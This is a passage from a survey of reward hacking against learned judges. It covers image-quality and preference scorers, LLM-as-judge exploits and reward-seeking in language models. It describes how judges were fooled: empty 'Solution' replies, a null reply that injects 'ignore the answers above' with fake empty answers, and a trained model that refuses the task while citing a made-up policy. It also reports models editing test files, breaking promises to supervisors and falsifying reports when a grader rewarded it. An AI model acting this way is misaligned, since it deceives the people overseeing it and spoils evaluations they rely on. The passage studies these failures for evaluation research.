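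*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applies the method to text, using human judges to compare language models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten text reward models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge instead of people. On the 450 most disputed comparisons, the reward models agreed with the judge between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time. The model that came last had done markedly better on a standard benchmark.

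The agreement rates show which models to trust when two disagree, not how often each model is wrong in ordinary use. When two models choose opposite answers, only one can be right, and the ten rates average 49.9%. The low figure therefore does not mean that the model is usually wrong.

The same design would suit preference models. Testing five of them at six score levels would take only 120 pairs. Both pictures in a pair would have to come from the same prompt, because the models' scores aren't comparable across prompts.

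An audit based on disagreement can't find errors that all the scorers share. All five preference models favor attractive faces, so a pair in which an attractive face hides a defect might never reach the raters. Adding a scorer without that preference, such as plain CLIP or an artifact detector, would make the raters more likely to see such a pair.

### Attacks that people check

The attacks on quality metrics described earlier limited how far each pixel could change, and nobody checked whether people could see the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, had people do the checking. Their attack looks for an image that maximizes

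λ × (score − human rating of the original)² − visible distance from the original

The first term rewards a large scoring error and the second penalizes visible changes. A larger λ allows more visible changes. Formulas for visible distance are unreliable, so the researchers made 32 versions of each image with different values of λ. Fifteen observers saw each version and its original for one second each and said whether the two looked different. A version qualified if observers failed to notice a difference 75% of the time. For each image, the researchers kept the qualifying version whose score had changed most.

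They attacked four metrics in this way, with 12 starting images and four distance formulas, producing 192 counterexamples. On ordinary images, the metrics' rank correlations with human ratings were about 0.9 or higher. On sets of the 12 originals and their 12 counterexamples, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.24.

The counterexamples look the same as the originals, so an auditor who saw only the pictures would find nothing new wrong with them. An auditor can detect the error only by also comparing the scores, which differ greatly between each original and its counterexample.

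Another metric would often have revealed the exploit. When Zhang and colleagues tested each metric on counterexamples made for the others, its correlation with human ratings stayed above 0.8 in 43 of 48 cases. This supports using disagreement between scorers to detect exploits, at least when attackers optimize for only one scorer. An attack designed to transfer between metrics, such as SEGA, could escape detection more often.

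Limiting pixel changes does not guarantee that people won't notice them. One attack on the metric BRISQUE, with changes limited to 8/255, left visible noise that made the picture worse. When the researchers maximized the score alone, pictures with annoying distortions scored higher on all four metrics.

### How much raters agree

An audit can only detect defects that its raters notice. Suppose a tenth of a trained generator's pictures have a new defect, such as a sixth finger. If every rater notices it and rejects those pictures, the win rate falls from 50% to 45%, and 784 comparisons are enough to detect the drop. If only 30% of raters notice it and the rest choose at random, the win rate falls only to 48.5%, and the audit needs about 8,700 comparisons.

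Fast ratings make such oversights more likely. In two examples from HPSv3's data collection, annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average to choose between two pictures, and the fastest took about a second.

Published agreement rates vary widely:

- In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of generated images. When two of them both made a choice, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties included, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.
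- In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), the judgments were unanimous on 73.8% of 160 image pairs, with a kappa of 0.69.
- In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of video scorers, raters made the same 240 comparisons between trained generators in three separate passes. Any two passes agreed on only 59.4% of them on average, with a kappa of 0.18.

The disagreement in *IsoVRBench* was systematic. The ratings within each pass ranked the three generators consistently, but the rankings differed between passes. A developer who ran only one pass could have confidently drawn a conclusion that the next pass would contradict, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not have fixed this.

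Raters in the same study did far better when the videos differed by one deliberate edit, with agreement between 84% and 100% depending on the kind of edit. So people may be good at recognizing a defect in a controlled pair even if their general preferences are a poor guide to which generator is better.

Narrow questions can help with ordinary pictures too. For prompt requirements about text in the picture, Wang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their majority 84% of the time. For comparison, a vision-language judge in *Generation Navigator* (2026) matched people's overall preferences in about 70.3% of comparisons, excluding ties. On ImageReward's test set, Ma and colleagues found that MPS did best at 67.5%, followed by HPSv3 at 66.8%.

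Wang and colleagues also tested their training method, Pref-GRPO, with imperfect preferences. They reversed 10% of the judge's choices at random, which they describe as roughly the usual rate of human disagreement, and the results got only slightly worse. Disagreement in the studies above was mostly higher than 10%, and random reversals can't reproduce a bias that raters share, such as a taste for attractive faces.

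### Keeping only the pairs that people agree on

HPSv3 filtered out disagreement by keeping only those of its own annotated pairs with a confidence score above 95%, though the paper gives the threshold as 90% in other places. The score isn't simply the share of matching votes, since one example scores 0.98 with eight of nine annotators in agreement.

A strict cutoff for annotator agreement strongly favors easy pairs. Suppose a pair stays in the data only if at least 18 of 19 annotators agree. A pair that splits the population 95 to 5 has a 75% chance of staying, while one that splits it 60 to 40 has a chance of about one in 1,200.

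An agreement cutoff for image pairs removes random errors, but it can also remove evidence of defects. If 30% of annotators notice a malformed hand in a polished picture and reject it, the pair fails the cutoff, and the scorer doesn't learn from it that the hand was a fault. If nobody notices the hand, the pair may pass easily with the flawed picture as the winner. Guo and colleagues make a similar objection about taste, because unconventional preferences show up mainly as disagreement.

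The filter did not cover about 41% of HPSv3's 1.5 million training pairs, which came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the choices of Midjourney users.

Rater agreement is hard to compare between datasets. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for their own dataset and 59.9% for HPSv2's. Wu and colleagues had reported 78.1% for HPSv2's test set, but they used a different measure. High agreement can also result from easy pairs rather than careful raters.

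### Calibration

If a scorer is well calibrated, people prefer its choice in about 70% of the pairs for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 70%. Developers could use these probabilities to spot likely mistakes, and ignore the scorer's choices when the probability is close to 50%.

To measure calibration, researchers sort pairs into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with what people chose. *RewardUQ* (2026) summarizes the gaps as the expected calibration error:

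error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − share that people preferred|

The following table uses invented figures for one scorer on 1,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 pairs whose images an optimizer changed to raise the score.

| Average predicted probability | Ordinary pairs | People agreed | Optimized pairs | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 54% | 50 | 52% |
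| 75% | 350 | 76% | 150 | 60% |
| 95% | 250 | 94% | 800 | 55% |

The scorer's calibration error rises from 1 percentage point on ordinary pairs to 34 points on optimized pairs, where it predicts an average of 90% agreement with people but gets only 56%. A developer who saw only the results on ordinary pairs would have no reason to doubt the scorer.

Real reward models can be poorly calibrated even when nothing is being optimized against them. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline reward model for text had a calibration error of 26.7% on an ordinary benchmark, compared with 5.2% for the best new model.

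### HPSv3's uncertainty

HPSv3 goes beyond a single score by predicting a bell curve for each image, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that people prefer image 1 is the average of the usual formula over both curves:

P(1 over 2) = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), with r₁ and r₂ drawn from the two curves

Suppose image 1's mean is 2 points higher. The probability is 88% if both standard deviations are 0, about 82% if both are 1, and about 67% if both are 3.

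The training loss is −log of the probability the scorer gave to the image people chose. If the scorer gave image 1 a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13 when people chose image 1 and 2.13 when they chose image 2. At 67%, the losses are 0.40 and about 1.1. Training therefore favors a large σ for images whose comparisons are hard to predict and a small σ for the others.

The bell curves are symmetric, so the model always predicts that the image with the higher mean will win, whatever σ is. The new loss can therefore improve accuracy only by changing the means the model learns. Compared with the ordinary loss, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on PickScore's test set, 0.7 on ImageReward's and 0.1 on HPSv2's. These gains do not establish that the probabilities are calibrated.

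### Confidence in optimized images

Choosing the highest-scoring of many existing images doesn't by itself ruin calibration. In the earlier bell-curve example, an image's expected quality depends only on its score, not on whether it was the best of 100 or the first one drawn. If the scorer's predictions are right at every score, they stay right for the winners. But a test set contains few images with extreme scores, so developers can't easily check the scorer's predictions where accuracy matters most.

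An optimizer that alters images can make a scorer miscalibrated, because it can raise the score without improving the picture. Suppose it raises an image's PickScore by 3 points with an invisible pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% of people will prefer the altered image to the original, but people who can't see the pattern will choose the altered image only about half the time.

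HPSv3's predicted uncertainty, σ, might not help detect exploits. The model learned σ from people's disagreement over its training images, so σ can be low for an image unlike any of them if it doesn't resemble the ones people disagreed about. The model also computes σ from the same features as the score, μ, so an attacker could lower σ while raising μ. Subtracting a multiple of σ from the reward would discourage a generator from making images with high σ, but it would also reward any exploit that makes σ too small.

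There appears to be no published test of whether an image scorer stays calibrated on images optimized to raise its score. The closest work is GARDO, which argues that learned rewards are accurate only within the range of their training data. It measures uncertainty by how much a scorer disagrees with two others, because it considers that training and comparing many copies of one model would take too much computation for image generators. Its results don't show whether people would have judged the images it flagged as uncertain to be overrated.

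Researchers could test this directly by training a generator on HPSv3 and saving it at regular intervals. People would compare each saved version's pictures with the original generator's, and researchers would check their choices against HPSv3's predicted probabilities. Estimating agreement to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent comparisons per bin, so five bins would need about 1,920 for each saved version. The same votes would show whether σ grows as the predictions get worse.

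## What image scorers show about AI judges of other AI systems

Developers also use AI models to judge the text, code and pictures that other AI models produce. Like image scorers, these judges stand in for people, rank systems on benchmarks and supply training rewards. Researchers have attacked them, trained models against them and compared their judgments with people's, so each finding about image scorers can be checked against evidence about AI judges.

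### Length and style

The length and style of an answer can sway text judges, much as saturated color raises some image scorers' ratings. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found this effect in text judges. As with saturation, part of the gain may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Length and saturation are also easy for a model to change.

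Benchmark developers try to correct for judges' biases. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. It reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, meant to offset the judge's preference for long answers. Zheng and colleagues submitted a short, worthless reply designed to fool the judge. It had a raw win rate of 76.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The corrected score was higher because the reply had won despite being short.

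A correction for style did little better against a different exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learned to deceive judges. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, it won more than 95% of comparisons without the style correction and scored 86% to 91% with it. Like VMAF's repair, each correction addresses only an exploit that is already known.

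### A colon that counts as an answer

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, but an AI judge can still mark a nearly empty response correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model being trained had shortened its responses to fewer than 30 tokens, typically phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

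The judge received a question, the correct answer and the model's response, and only had to say whether the response matched the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space and a colon, on five collections of questions, so every "yes" from the judge was an error.

| Judge | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
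| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judges' accuracy on normal responses did not reveal how often they would accept empty ones. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did (a kappa of 0.88 versus 0.80), but it accepted empty responses five times as often.

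A language model can write any string of tokens, and this one learned the trigger during training, without anyone attacking the judge. Nobody knows whether an image generator would likewise learn the faint pixel patterns that fool scorers.

### One reply for every instruction

Zheng and colleagues built "null models", programs that give the same reply to every instruction. Replies that only praised themselves had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The successful reply imitated the format of the judge's prompt. It included an order to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake instruction to "output nothing" and two fake empty answers. The judge compared the fake answers, found no difference and tended to pick the first. The researchers arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for the null model, whatever the order of the real answers.

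This reply alone had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The researchers then put a string of meaningless tokens in front of it. To tune the string, they changed tokens at random, queried GPT-4 and kept the changes that helped. They used only public instructions from another source, so the string had to work on benchmark questions it had not been tuned on.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified entry at the time |
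|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The string is the text version of a universal perturbation. The fake form has no close equivalent in attacks on PickScore or HPSv2, because those scorers receive no written instructions that an image could override. A text judge reads its instructions and the answer as one stream of text, so it can treat part of the answer as instructions. Vision-language judges fall between image scorers and text judges, since words printed on a picture can mislead them.

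### How well the repairs worked

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject empty responses, such as an opening sentence with no solution after it. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary judgments and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, almost never accepted an empty response and still agreed with people on normal ones (a kappa of 0.90).

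Most of the improvement came from the ordinary judgments. A judge trained on those alone, from the same base model, had an average error rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6%. The extra examples mainly helped with the worst cases, reducing the highest error rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test triggers were not in the training data but were of the same kind, and the researchers did not optimize new triggers against the repaired judge.

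Hiding the question from the judge also helped when the answer was a number. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to 0%. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often can't assess the answer without seeing the question, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

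A simple program can detect when the same reply is repeated for every instruction. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a cheater could use a language model to write less obvious replies.

### When the second judge is fooled too

Checking one image scorer with another can miss reward hacking if both have the same bias. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case in text. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained language models to score well with the smaller judges, and had the gold-standard judge score those models' outputs.

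Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. When models were trained on these judges, the small judge's score rose to the maximum while the gold-standard score eventually fell, the usual pattern of overoptimization. Larger judges delayed this decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Both scores rose with other small judges, which reasoned before scoring, but the researchers read the answers and found that the higher scores were misleading. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then wrote a marker that seemed to end the response, added a note praising the refusal and made up a policy to justify it. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

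The trick still worked on the gold-standard judge after the judge's instructions were rewritten to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, which gave the model a score of 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The same model scored only 39.1% on that benchmark's hard prompts, but another model, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them.

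The small reasoning judges probably picked up part of the shared weakness from the written reasoning of the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, which they were trained on. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, models trained on those judges no longer fooled the gold-standard judge. Before any models were trained on them, the two kinds of judge had similar agreement scores, 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100 for the smaller size. Copying from gpt-oss-120b doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, so unrelated judges can share a weakness too.

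This affects how to read the earlier overoptimization curves, which used a larger model in place of human judges. Such a curve can keep rising while the answers become worthless, so it may show the damage too late or not at all.

Voting among judges helps only if they fail on different questions. On competition mathematics, the response "Solution" fooled GPT-4o 35.9% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 32.2% and o1 9.9%. A two-out-of-three vote would accept it 16% of the time if the judges' errors were independent, and 32% of the time if every question that fooled a stronger judge also fooled the weaker ones. In both cases, o1 alone would do better.

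### How multimodal judges differ from people

Judges that read both images and text can be compared more closely with image scorers. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 people to compare pairs of generated images overall and on six attributes, then gave the same pairs to several models. The table shows how strongly each model's ratings correlated with people's.

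| Judge | Overall | Requested objects | Anatomy | Artifacts | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.50 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 | 0.40 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

These models are now old, and only one person rated each pair, so some of the disagreement is noise in the human ratings. A more lasting finding is that people's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the requested objects were present, while Claude's correlated strongly with that one. A generator trained on Claude's ratings might therefore learn to add missing objects before it learned to fix defects, much as training on object detectors led to simple scenes.

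A controlled test revealed a weakness in judging anatomy, which looks no harder than style in the table. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 50,000 pictures of a human body from a 3D model, half of them with joints set outside the normal range, and asked whether each body was anatomically correct. This was easy for people, but much harder for multimodal models to learn than judging how objects are arranged. Multimodal models therefore have trouble with defects too, not just small scorers such as HPSv2.

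Newer judges are better but still trail people on some tests. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks, including image generation and editing. GPT-4o chose the better response 59% of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, and people more than 90%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 75% to 80%. The benchmark includes only pairs on which experts strongly agreed, which raises the human figure but also means the judges failed on fairly clear cases.

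The newest results, from November 2026, concern pixel art, which is drawn one colored square at a time. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write code to draw or edit pictures for 100 tasks. Ten people with art backgrounds ranked all 1,200 results, and the AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, scored each one separately. The researchers then compared each person, and the judge, with the average ranking of the other nine people.

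The judge's agreement with the group was 0.554 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ten people's own scores ranged from 0.465 to 0.649. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the group, close to the average person's 79%. Other judges did worse. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than only one of the ten people, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lower than all of them.

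On ordinary pixel art, the best judge predicts the group's taste about as well as another trained person does. But nobody had trained the models to score well with it, and judging the work of models trained that way is a harder test for any scorer.

### A judge that ranks its own model first

An AI judge may also prefer outputs from its own model or from other models by the same developer. Image scorers rarely have this bias because they don't generate the images they score.

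In PixelBench, GPT-6 Astra judged its own pictures and ranked itself first. It probably deserved first place, because nine of the ten human raters also ranked it first, as did two competing models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The judge might still have given GPT-6 Astra too large a margin. On average, the judge ranked its pictures 2.52 and people ranked them 3.34, so the judge placed them 0.82 places higher. Across all 12 models, the judge and people differed by an average of 0.52 places. But the judge favored DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another company's model, by more, 1.04 places. The judge's rankings were also more spread out than people's, and it ranked the last-placed model lower than people did. These figures are compatible with a small self-preference but don't establish one.

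A better test would have several models judge their own and one another's pictures, then compare how each model ranks its own pictures with how the other models and people rank them. Hiding the models' names, as PixelBench does, isn't enough, because a model might favor its own style without recognizing it as its own.

### Differences that cut both ways

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't use gradients to make tiny changes to it, as they can with pixels. This makes triggers harder to find, and anyone who reads the answer can usually see them. But Zheng and colleagues' attack needed only queries and random changes, and Zhao and colleagues' model found its triggers through ordinary training. Discrete tokens therefore offer some protection against invisible changes but little against reward hacking.

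Unlike image preference models, AI judges can reason, and in principle they can also run code, look up facts or zoom in on a hand. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, judges trained to reason at greater length were harder to exploit in simple ways, but they led models to more elaborate deceptions. The judges in these attacks could only read and write text, so we can't conclude much from the results about judges with tools. A judge that had to find and quote the promised 350-word essay would probably have noticed that it was missing.

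The strongest reason to expect text and code to be safer than images is that some text and code tasks can be checked exactly. A program can run tests or check a proof, but it can't verify that a picture is beautiful. An answer-checking program would also reject a bare colon. But these programs can be too rigid. On the benchmark VerifyBench, the rule-based checker math-verify was right 67% of the time, compared with 95% for Master-RM-32B, a larger version of the repaired judge. Models can also exploit whatever an exact check doesn't cover. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, rewarded two models for passing coding tests, both learned to edit the test files.

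Human oversight is probably weaker for text than for images. A person can see a sixth finger in seconds, but finding a false step in a long argument may take hours and require an expert. The image evidence therefore probably understates how long an exploit in text could go unnoticed. Crude exploits are the exception. Anyone who read Llama's refusal to write an essay would have seen the problem at once, although two strong AI judges missed it.

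### When the judged system can model its judge

An image generator trained on HPSv2 learns to make saturated pictures, but there is no evidence that it represents HPSv2 or would produce different pictures if told that another scorer was in use. A language model, by contrast, can form beliefs about who will grade its work and act on those beliefs. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behavior earns the reward.

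A model that serves the user and one that serves the grader give the same answer when the grader rewards what the user wants, so they are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, OpenAI, July 2026) therefore creates a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the user wants.

They train two copies of a model on made-up documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code, say list comprehensions, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compute

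grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The reversal matters because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might write them because it inferred that users like them too. The documents never show a model following either preference, so the copies can't just be imitating what they read.

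The researchers teach the belief through training because models can recognize that a prompt is a test. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between that preference and the users' as a test, and wrote the code in the style users preferred.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. The gap between the grader and each rival authority (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) grew during training. Gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. These results are averages over 14 kinds of coding task. The rise was clear on simple Python problems but smaller and less certain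 on some others.

A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
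|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of these documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though the same documents described its developer's leadership asking for the opposite. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

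The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained into reward hacking had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less strongly. The measure worked less well on a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly toward the grader on three of four kinds of task.

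Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, most of the tasks were short, and the researchers had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. A null result on a new model could therefore mean that the documents had failed to plant the belief. Future models might also notice that someone had planted it.

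Models seem to recognize tests increasingly often. 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, a Chinese trade article on the research, reports that Apollo Research counted how often this happened in the same training run. In alignment tests, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test in 20.6% of cases, up from 2%.

Reward-seeking weakens human audits, the main remedy for image exploits. Auditing an image generator works because the pictures people check come from the same process as the pictures users receive. But if a language model behaves differently when it expects to be graded, an audit that finds nothing wrong can still be poor evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate in tests could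 mean that the models cheat less everywhere, but it could also mean that they recognize the tests.

### The case for carrying the findings over

The best argument for generalizing from images is that the theory applies to any learned judge whose scores someone optimizes. The text experiments are a hard test of this. Zhao and colleagues used large general models as judges and gave them the correct answer, which made their task much easier than judging beauty. These judges were still exploited, so exploits don't come only from small models or vague standards.

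In both image scoring and text evaluation, judges that agreed well with people on ordinary outputs failed on outputs optimized for high scores, and a second judge sometimes scored the damaged outputs highly too. Several differences make text riskier, because a language model can output the exact words that trigger a high score, a judge can mistake part of an answer for instructions, and people need longer to check the result.

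### The case against

The opposing argument is that the shared theory is too general to be useful. Almost everyone expects a learned judge to have some errors, and a developer can't learn from the image evidence which errors a text judge has, how often they occur or what will fix them. Nobody could have predicted from saturated pictures that a text judge would accept a colon as a correct answer, or that a 72-billion-parameter judge would do so more often than a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on a modest set of examples nearly eliminated the errors caused by known triggers, while image scorers have no comparably successful repair for artifacts. Exact checks can also replace the learned judge in some tasks.

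Most of the text attacks also used judges from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's results on pixel art show how much judges have improved on ordinary outputs, but not how reliable the model would be as a training reward. The image evidence also doesn't cover reward-seeking, which may turn out to be the more serious problem.

Image scorers are a better guide to how to test an AI judge than to its error rates or the repairs that will work, which developers have to measure for each judge. A developer who wants to use GPT-6 Astra as a reward should test it as they would an image scorer, by training a model against it, having people read the highest-scoring answers, and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. If the model being trained can reason about its grader, the developer also needs to check whether it behaves the same way when it believes the grader rewards something else.
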